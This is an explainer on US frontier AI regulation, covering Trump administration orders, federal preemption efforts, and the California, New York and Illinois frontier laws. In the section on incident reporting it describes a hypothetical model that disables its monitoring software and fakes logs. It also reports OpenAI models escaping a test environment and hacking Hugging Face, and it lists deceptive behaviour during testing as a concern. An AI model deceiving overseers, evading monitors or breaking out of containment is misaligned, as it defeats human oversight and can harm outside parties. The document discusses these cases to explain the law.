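# US Politics of Frontier AI Regulation: the Trump Administration, the Super PACs and Congress

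## Frontier AI, the safety concerns and who can regulate it

Frontier AI regulation in the United States consists of the laws, presidential orders and voluntary agreements that apply to the most capable AI models and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Little of it is binding at the national level. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, finds that no federal law governs the development of AI systems, so binding rules are left to the states. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has tried to override those state rules, members of Congress have drafted competing bills to replace them, and donors have spent heavily on the 2026 elections to influence who will vote on those bills.

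### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The models that meet this definition change as AI improves, so many laws instead cover any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly feed text and other data through the model, measure how far its output falls from the target, and adjust the model's weights slightly to shrink the error. Weights are the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds to an input. The figure of 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros, is the total number of operations for the whole training run, not a speed. President Biden's order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also set a threshold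 for computing clusters of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that rate would need 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a month or more is a better guess.

Lawyers describe the amount of computing used in training as a proxy for what a model can do, for example in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. A company knows roughly how much computing it will use before training begins, but it learns what the model can do only by testing it. The proxy can be wrong, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computing, and a specialized model can be dangerous at a far smaller size. Biden's White House partly addressed this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data,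 and by letting the Commerce Department revise the thresholds. Trump's June 2026 order on testing instead relies on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### What people fear from these models

Six concerns drive most of the proposals:

- A model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws could let attackers hit many targets at once, including hospitals and power grids. Defenders can use the same skill to find and patch the flaws, so access to the model matters a lot.
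- A model could help someone without training to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon.
- Developers or users could lose control of a model, meaning that it acts outside what they can direct or stop. Incidents in 2026 supplied real cases.
- Thieves or foreign governments could steal a model's weights. Anyone who holds a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't take it back.
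- A model could deceive its developers, for instance by behaving well in tests and differently afterwards. This one undermines the defenses against the others, because testing is how developers and governments find out about most dangers.
- AI could speed up AI research, as models take over more of the work of building their successors. Abilities might then advance faster than anyone can test them or legislate for them.

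Federal policy already covered most of this list in 2023, though not AI that speeds up AI research. Biden's White House named weapons, automated cyberattacks and the evasion of human control "through means of deception or obfuscation" as signs of a dangerous model, and wanted to know how companies protected their model weights.

The concerns also differ in how well they fit the work of existing government agencies. Cyberattack, weapons and theft involve human enemies, which large US agencies already exist to deal with. Loss of control and deception are problems with the model itself, which no agency has traditionally handled. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift in federal attention since 2023 from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from outside attack.

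### Congress, the president and the states

Congress can bind AI companies nationwide by passing a statute. It has the widest powers of any body that could regulate AI, but has used them least. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described mandatory testing before release as an option Congress might consider.

The president uses executive orders to announce the executive branch's policy and tell federal officials what to do. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, explains that an order is not a law, so the president can put a duty on a private company only by using a power that Congress has already granted. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies for national defense. The next president can also revoke an order with a signature.

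States do not need authorization from Congress to regulate AI because they hold the police power, a general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. In *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*, Schmidt attributes the recent run of state AI laws to the slowness of Congress. Some of those laws, including California's, deal specifically with frontier models.

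Much of the politics concerns preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law supreme over state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for Congress, describes its forms. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by writing a clause that identifies the ones it wants to displace. Courts can also infer preemption, either because federal rules fill a field so completely that they leave no room for state law, or because a state law conflicts with federal law. A conflict exists when a company can't obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. In every case, the courts ask what Congress intended. They have sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to override the states' police powers unless it made that clear, though Adkins and colleagues note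 that the Supreme Court applies this presumption inconsistently.

How much state law survives depends on whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling. Duke University (2022) describes floor preemption as federal minimum requirements with a clause that saves stricter state laws. A ceiling bars states from adding rules. For example, if Congress required every frontier developer to publish a safety plan and a state also required an outside audit of the plan, the audit requirement would stand under a floor but not under a ceiling.

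There is a serious case for a federal ceiling. Without one, a company that sells one model nationwide would face dozens of overlapping and perhaps contradictory regimes, and federal agencies can gather expertise that a state legislature can't. Opponents reply that states can try out policies and answer more directly to their voters, and that state courts compensate people whom federal regulators failed to protect. Adkins and colleagues show that both arguments are much older than AI. AI is unusual in how little federal law exists to preempt state law. A ceiling is only as protective as the federal rule that comes with it, and Congress could in principle bar state laws and enact nothing in their place. Bullock observes that advocates of preemption now use "federal framework" as a euphemism for it, because the public likes the idea of federal AI policy far more than the idea of stopping the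 states. A proposal's name is therefore a poor guide to how protective it is, which depends on what federal duty, if any, comes with the ban. This matters greatly for frontier safety because, according to Just Security, the state laws that the White House most wants preempted are those that make frontier developers report to the state or that expose them to liability for catastrophic harm.

An executive order alone can't preempt state law, because a president's instruction to federal staff is not the kind of federal law that the Supremacy Clause places above state law. A federal agency's regulation can preempt state law, but the agency needs authority from Congress to issue it. Bullock makes the point about Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, which neither struck those laws down nor claimed to, although many headlines treated it as if it had. Trump can tell the Justice Department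 to sue a state, or tell agencies to look for grants they might withhold, and his order does both, but the state law stays in force until a court or Congress acts. Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025) also says that preemption is Congress's job.

That gives anyone with a stake in AI rules a reason to care who sits in Congress. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates or their campaigns. Its spending on advertisements and other efforts for or against a candidate is known as independent expenditures.

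### From Biden's order to the AI Action Plan

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the term "dual-use foundation model" for roughly what people now call a frontier model. The term covered broadly useful models with at least tens of billions of weights that performed, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously endanger security or public health. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from accessing the dangerous abilities. This was sensible because users can get around safeguards, and someone who steals a model can remove them.

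The order's main requirement for frontier models was reporting. Companies building or planning to build these models had to tell the government about their training runs and how they secured them, who held the model weights and how they were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Until federal testing guidance existed, those results had to include any tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

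Commerce sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before its 90-day deadline. In September it proposed a standing requirement in the Federal Register (2024), under which developers would report every quarter on the past three months and on their plans for the next six. Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) explains that the proposal kept the 10^26 threshold. The legal power came from the Defense Production Act, a slightly odd basis for a public safety rule but the one available under existing law, so Commerce had to argue largely from the needs of the defense industry. It said that weapons makers would build these models into their products, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable and secure, and that the government also had to prepare for adversaries who would use them.

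Biden's order required companies only to report, not to pass a test, obtain a license or wait for approval before releasing a model. Critics worried more about what would come next, and they had some reason to, because Biden also told the Department of Homeland Security to study chemical, biological and nuclear risks from AI and recommend ways to regulate the training, deployment and publication of models that might pose them. Trump's officials later wrote that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime."

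Trump revoked Biden's Order 14110 on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which range from climate policy to sanctions. Some accounts, including a law-firm timeline on Mondaq, say that Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later, revoked Biden's AI policies. But that order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), already refers to Order 14110 as revoked.

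Trump followed up on 23 January with Order 14179, which declared it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." He had his advisers review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days. The only fault in AI systems that the order mentions is ideological bias.

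The White House released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan has three parts, on speeding up innovation, building data centers and their power supply, and leading abroad. The White House's *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* argues that the country with the biggest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the economic and security benefits. If that is right, a rule that slows American developers harms national security as well as the economy, and safety advocates have to take that harm into account. Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* (2025) counts more than 90 policy actions in the plan, most of them on matters such as permits, power lines, worker training, government purchasing and exports. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) says agencies should keep AI money away from states with burdensome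 rules but Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws," a milder position on the states than what followed.

Only a handful of the AI Action Plan's 30 sections deal with frontier risk, though they are not trivial. The plan says the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks in cyberattack and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to evaluate systems for these risks. It also says the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and proposes a research program, run by the Defense Department's research agency, on control and interpretability (working out why a model does what it does). Other sections cover planning for AI incidents and helping developers guard against hackers and insiders. *Ten Highlights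 of the White House’s AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) singles out the evaluation section for praise.

The plan's toughest language is about biology. Institutions that take federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the White House wanted to enforce this rather than rely on voluntary promises. The plan places no comparable requirement on AI developers. CAISI is to evaluate their models "in partnership with" them, and the plan does not replace the reporting duty that Trump revoked in January.

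## What the state frontier AI laws require

Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have put duties directly on frontier developers, but only California's law is in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed that law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but she negotiated an amendment that she signed on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with one close to California's, so descriptions of the RAISE Act from 2025 are often out of date.

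Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The bill had sponsors from both parties and passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Illinois and New York laws both take effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20% of the US population but 40% of the country's AI market, which would make their rules something like a national standard, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

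### What the laws have in common

The three laws share most of their wording, which comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model past the threshold of 10^26 operations, including later training to adapt or improve the model. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most duties apply to large developers, of which there are probably a handful today, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

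The laws target catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model contributes to it by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

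A large developer has four main duties:

- It must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework covers ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model could be catastrophic, what it does about that, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally.
- It must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an old one. The report summarizes the company's risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators took part.
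- It must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
- It must report critical safety incidents to the state.

Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They can black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details in what they publish, as long as they describe what they removed and why.

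The company writes its own framework, so it largely sets the standard it must meet. A state can fine a large developer for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one, which gives companies a reason to make few, vague promises. The argument for this design is that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily but had no obligation to follow them. Under these laws, a company that rushes to drop a safeguard to match a competitor must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

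Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents, publish a basic transparency report and avoid false statements. But in all three states, the fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

### Where they differ

The details below come from California's act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (the amended RAISE Act), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

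| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| What large developers publish | Safety framework and transparency reports | Same | Same, plus audit results |
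| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
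| Disclosure statement and fee | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Most of the Illinois duties start in 2027, because the act postpones only the framework and the audit. The law firm Wilson Sonsini also gives 2027 for most provisions, though some summaries say nearly all the duties start in 2028.

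The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger, or about a breach of the state's act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. Illinois also amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a breach in good faith.

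The biggest difference is that, from 2028, Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with its own framework and with the rules on frameworks and disclosure. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. The act doesn't require the auditor to test a model or judge whether the framework is strict enough.

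TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations," as WTOP News reports. In California, the July 2025 draft of SB 53 delayed yearly audits until 2030 to give what the State Assembly called a nascent industry of AI auditors time to grow. The final act doesn't require audits. TechNet's objection would be stronger if auditors had to certify that models are safe. Checking whether a company did what it promised is closer to ordinary auditing, though a vague promise leaves the auditor a lot to interpret. Anthropic, which would have to pay for these audits, supported the Illinois bill.

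*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as part of an emerging patchwork of state laws. For frontier developers, the laws differ fairly little so far. A company that reports within 72 hours and passes the Illinois audit would meet most of the other two states' requirements, and the extra work would mainly be separate filings and fees. The laws could still diverge, because New York's new office may add reporting requirements by regulation.

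All three states also planned for federal rules. California and New York let their agencies accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own if it is at least as strict. Illinois would accept federal compliance for the act as a whole, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits. California's SB 53 includes a provision saying that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

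### One incident in three states

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, engineers at a large developer discover that a model the company uses in all three states has been switching off the software that monitors it and faking the logs. Nobody was running a test designed to provoke this, and the engineers conclude that it has materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception of the developer counts as a critical safety incident only when both of these conditions are true.

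The company would have to report the incident to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday, 4 March, and to California by 16 March. The 72-hour period in New York and Illinois starts when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't wait until its investigation is finished. If the engineers found that the model posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

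If the company reported the incident to none of the states, it could be fined up to $1 million in each, or $3 million in total. Fines for concealing a second incident could reach $7 million, because the cap rises to $3 million in New York and Illinois. California and New York could add fines if the company had also broken its own framework, but Illinois could not, because its framework requirement doesn't start until 2028. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum to count as a large developer, and a negligible share for the biggest developers.

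The public would not see an incident report, because all three laws exempt these reports from public records requests. The laws instead provide for anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. State officials may share the reports with other parts of government, so the main benefit of reporting is that it informs officials about incidents.

Many serious events would not trigger a report. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under SB 53, loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. The damage also seems to have been far below the catastrophic threshold. One could argue that the models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but this happened during an evaluation of hacking ability,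 so it isn't clear that the law required a report. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

### What the laws leave out

None of the three laws requires a license to build or release a model. New York and Illinois come closest, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but nothing about the safety of any model. Neither act requires an official to approve the statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus the fees owed.

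The laws also don't require any particular safety test or forbid the release of a model that does badly on one. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required safety tests before release (Lima-Strong 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law*). The original RAISE Act barred a large developer from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm," according to the text kept by the legal research site Counsel Stack. The amendment removed that rule, which was the only one in any of these acts that could have made a release illegal because the model was too dangerous.

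Both states weakened other provisions before enactment. The California State Assembly lists late changes to SB 53 that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower rules and limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. New York removed the audit and whistleblower provisions from its final act and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

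The laws cover the six concerns behind most proposals unevenly. They deal with weapons, loss of control and deception fairly directly. They deal with cyberattacks mainly when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a human hacker directs with a model's help fits the definition of catastrophic risk poorly. Frameworks must cover the security of unreleased weights, but a theft of weights is a reportable incident only if someone dies or is hurt, so the provision would not apply to a foreign government that copied a model and kept quiet. None of the acts mentions AI that speeds up AI research, although the summaries on internal use might reveal some of it. The laws do not cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

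### Enforcement so far

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The suit alleges public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, both of which apply to businesses of every kind (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

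These older laws offer Bonta remedies that SB 53 does not. SB 53 provides only a fine when a developer breaches its framework or reporting duties. In the OpenAI case, Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that he is also seeking $2,500 per violation. That is far below SB 53's $1 million cap, though a court could count a great many violations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

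Incident reports under SB 53 are confidential, so the first official information on how often developers file them will come from California's yearly summaries, which begin in 2027. In New York and Illinois, the first filings will be the disclosure statements that large developers need from 1 January.

### Laws on automated decisions

Politicians often discuss these frontier laws together with a different group of state laws, on automated decisions. The best known is Colorado's AI Act of May 2024, which the state has since rewritten. National Law Review explains that the 2024 act covered "high-risk" systems used in consequential decisions about consumers, such as decisions on jobs, housing, credit, insurance and education. It applied both to the companies that build such systems and to those that use them, and had no computing threshold.

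The Colorado act was meant to prevent unfair treatment of individuals in decisions about consumers, so it could cover a bank that screened loan applicants with a small, cheap model. The bank would have no duties under the frontier laws, which address catastrophic risks, meaning mass casualties and billion-dollar damage. Those laws require a frontier developer to manage such risks even when it is testing an unreleased model on its own computers, an activity the Colorado act was not designed to cover.

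In the preemption debate, the complaint that state AI laws burden small businesses has some force against a law like Colorado's, which reached ordinary employers and lenders, but very little against SB 53, whose main duties start at $500 million in revenue. A general federal ban on state AI laws would still remove both kinds of law.

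## The administration's campaign to override state AI laws

Since mid-2025, the Trump administration has asked Congress to ban state AI laws, prepared to sue states and withhold money from them, and lobbied individual legislatures. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no ban and the administration had won no court ruling against a state AI law. Its clearest success was in Utah, where a bill it opposed died. Colorado also weakened its AI Act while facing a federal lawsuit, though the state was already reconsidering the act.

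### Two failed bans in Congress

Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation into the 2025 budget bill. It passed the House, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework*. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort in the Senate, argued that state rules would hold back the market. State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected, as Quinlan recounts in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. The margin probably overstates Republican opposition to preemption, because senators who support a measure often vote against it once it is sure to lose.

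A moratorium passed by Congress would have had a stronger legal basis than anything the administration has tried since, but it might still have faced a challenge. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, calls the moratorium "likely unconstitutional." The best precedent for that view is probably *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress can't order states not to legislate, and that a valid preemption law has to regulate private parties. A moratorium without federal rules looks a lot like such an order. Its defenders could reply that Congress barred states from regulating airline fares when it deregulated the airlines in 1978. The Court in *Murphy* accepted that ban because it gave the airlines a right to be free of state rules.

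House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried again in November 2025, this time to attach the ban to the annual defense bill, which often carries unrelated measures. Trump backed him on social media, warning that China would "easily catch us" without a single federal standard. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, replied that the ban had nothing to do with defense. This attempt also failed. Meanwhile, the White House was drafting an executive order to counter state AI laws as far as it could without Congress.

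### What Order 14365 set in motion

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In it, he complained that fifty sets of state rules burden companies, especially start-ups, that some states force ideological bias into models, and that some regulate beyond their borders. Colorado's AI Act is the only state law he named. An executive order can't void a state law, so Trump assigned the tasks below. They come from the order's text, *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents.

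| Who | Assignment | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January; merged into a broader body in the fall |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March | Missed the deadline; no sign of a list since |
| Commerce Department | Deny certain broadband money to states on the list | 11 March | Still pending |
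| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that preempts conflicting state laws | 90 days after the list | Waiting for the list |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state AI laws | 11 March | Proposed on 1 July; not final |
| White House advisers | Recommend a law that preempts state AI laws | None | Released on 20 March; not enacted |

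Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that three of these were due on 11 March and all three were late. Commerce's delay matters most, because the broadband condition and the FCC's proceeding both depend on its list. Axios also noted that the agencies had little time to write novel policies that would survive in court.

Commerce's list could include the frontier laws, because Trump told the department to identify state laws that may force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, and the frontier laws mostly require disclosure. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the possible entries. The FCC's assignment is in principle a bigger threat to these laws, since a federal disclosure standard would overlap with much of SB 53 and might displace most of it. But the FCC regulates communications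 by wire and radio, which is an awkward basis for rules on training AI models. In Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026), Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union questioned whether the FCC or the FTC has authority to regulate AI or preempt states at all.

In the order, Trump told his advisers not to propose that Congress preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centers and computing infrastructure, or a state government's own purchase and use of AI. They could exempt other topics, but the order itself does not exempt laws on catastrophic risk. The exemptions limit only the proposal to Congress, so nothing in the order stops the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law.

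### Lawsuits against states

Trump told the Justice Department's task force to argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are unlawful for some other reason.

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts infer that a state may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily. Companies sell the same AI model nationwide, so one state's rules affect business everywhere else. But the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), a challenge to California's ban on the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight pens. Nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states, and farm groups said the state was dictating how the whole country raised pigs. The Court held that a law that treats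 local and outside sellers alike isn't invalid just because it has effects in other states. SB 53 also treats local and outside companies alike, and several of the companies it burdens most are Californian.

The administration would do better with the older balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church*, which survived the pork case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. Under that test, a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Government lawyers would need evidence of serious costs and would have to argue that preventing mass casualties is a small benefit.

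The argument that existing federal regulations preempt state laws is weaker for laws on frontier AI, because there are hardly any federal regulations on the subject for them to conflict with.

Defenders of the frontier laws have more reason to worry about a free speech challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle content such as hate speech. A developer could argue that requiring a safety framework compels speech in the same way. California would answer that states may require factual disclosures about a product, and that a plan for securing model weights is very different from an opinion about hate speech.

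No court has settled these questions for AI. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On 14 May 2026, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, said the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements. As Moriarty explains, the new act uses existing civil rights laws as its standard for bias, which removes much of the basis for the administration's complaint about ideology.

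It's hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed. Colorado had a working group in place by February, before the Justice Department's task force had filed a suit. Accounts of the department's role also conflict. A month after the rewrite, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reported that the White House had not indicated it would go to court against any state's AI law.

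In August 2026, the Justice Department sided with xAI again, against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its views in someone else's case. The ban was an odd target because the White House had said it wouldn't go after state laws that protect consumers and children.

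Neither the Colorado nor the Minnesota law is about catastrophic risk. In October, Attorney General Todd Blanche merged the single-purpose task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) The new body focuses mainly on misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters. It also coordinates the department's own civil suits on AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, so it can still sue states.

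### Broadband money

Congress created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program in 2021 to bring high-speed internet to places without it. After the Commerce Department approved every state's construction plan in August 2026, about $21 billion remained, partly because the administration had pushed down construction costs. States had expected to spend their share of the remaining money on related work such as telehealth and job training. Trump's order would make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for these "non-deployment" funds. He also told agencies to consider whether they could require states to promise not to enforce their AI laws while receiving other grants.

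The leading precedent is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), in which the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court required such conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the money. Congress wrote the drinking-age condition itself, but it didn't mention AI laws when it created the broadband program. Venzke, quoted in Roll Call, said the executive branch has limited power to change the terms of grants on its own. Trump's lawyers seem to have seen the problem, since the order limits the condition to what federal law allows and directs Commerce to explain how fragmented AI rules threaten broadband, presumably to show that the two are related.

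The Commerce Department has yet to test the theory. Its September notice put some of the leftover money toward a new round of construction bids and left other uses and the question of AI laws for later guidance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). Six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, then pressed the department to move faster, as Keith (2026) reports in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*. New Hampshire alone has nearly $200 million at stake. In Nebraska, a Republican state, the fate of more than $300 million was still undecided in late November, according to Bamer, in *Feds offer new agreement framework for states working with satellite providers*.

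These sums give states a reason to stay off Commerce's list, but the threat has shown little sign of working. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. The delay also hurts states that have passed no disputed AI law, so holding up the money is a clumsy way to punish the states that have.

### The FTC's deception theory

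On 1 July 2026, the FTC (2026) voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement applying the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive business practices to AI. In the commission's view, companies present their AI systems as accurate tools that serve the user's purposes, which amounts to an implied promise. A company that secretly steers its model toward an ideological goal would break that promise and deceive its customers, even if it did so to obey a state law. The commission concludes that a state law requiring such steering is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

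Under the commission's text, a company may be able to avoid deceiving users by telling them truthfully what its model aims to do, as the extract in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) shows. If a state made a lender adjust its AI system to reduce racial disparities, the lender could obey both the state and the federal government by making the adjustment and disclosing it.

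The FTC's remaining argument is that the state law obstructs the purposes of Congress. It relies on *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), a case about natural gas companies. Moriarty, a former adviser to Biden's FTC chair, says later decisions have narrowed this kind of preemption considerably. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Moriarty also doubts the implied promise. In *International Harvester*, a leading case on unfair practices, the commission refused to treat silence about a product's dangers as deception, because doing so could make almost any omission deceptive.

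EPIC (2026) objects that obeying a consumer protection law isn't deceptive and that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. The second objection is slightly too broad if it covers every FTC action, because a valid FTC regulation can preempt state law. But a policy statement only gives the commission's view of an existing statute, which Congress didn't write to displace state AI laws. The digital rights group EFF (2026) also objects on First Amendment grounds that the statement would have the commission judge which AI outputs are accurate enough.

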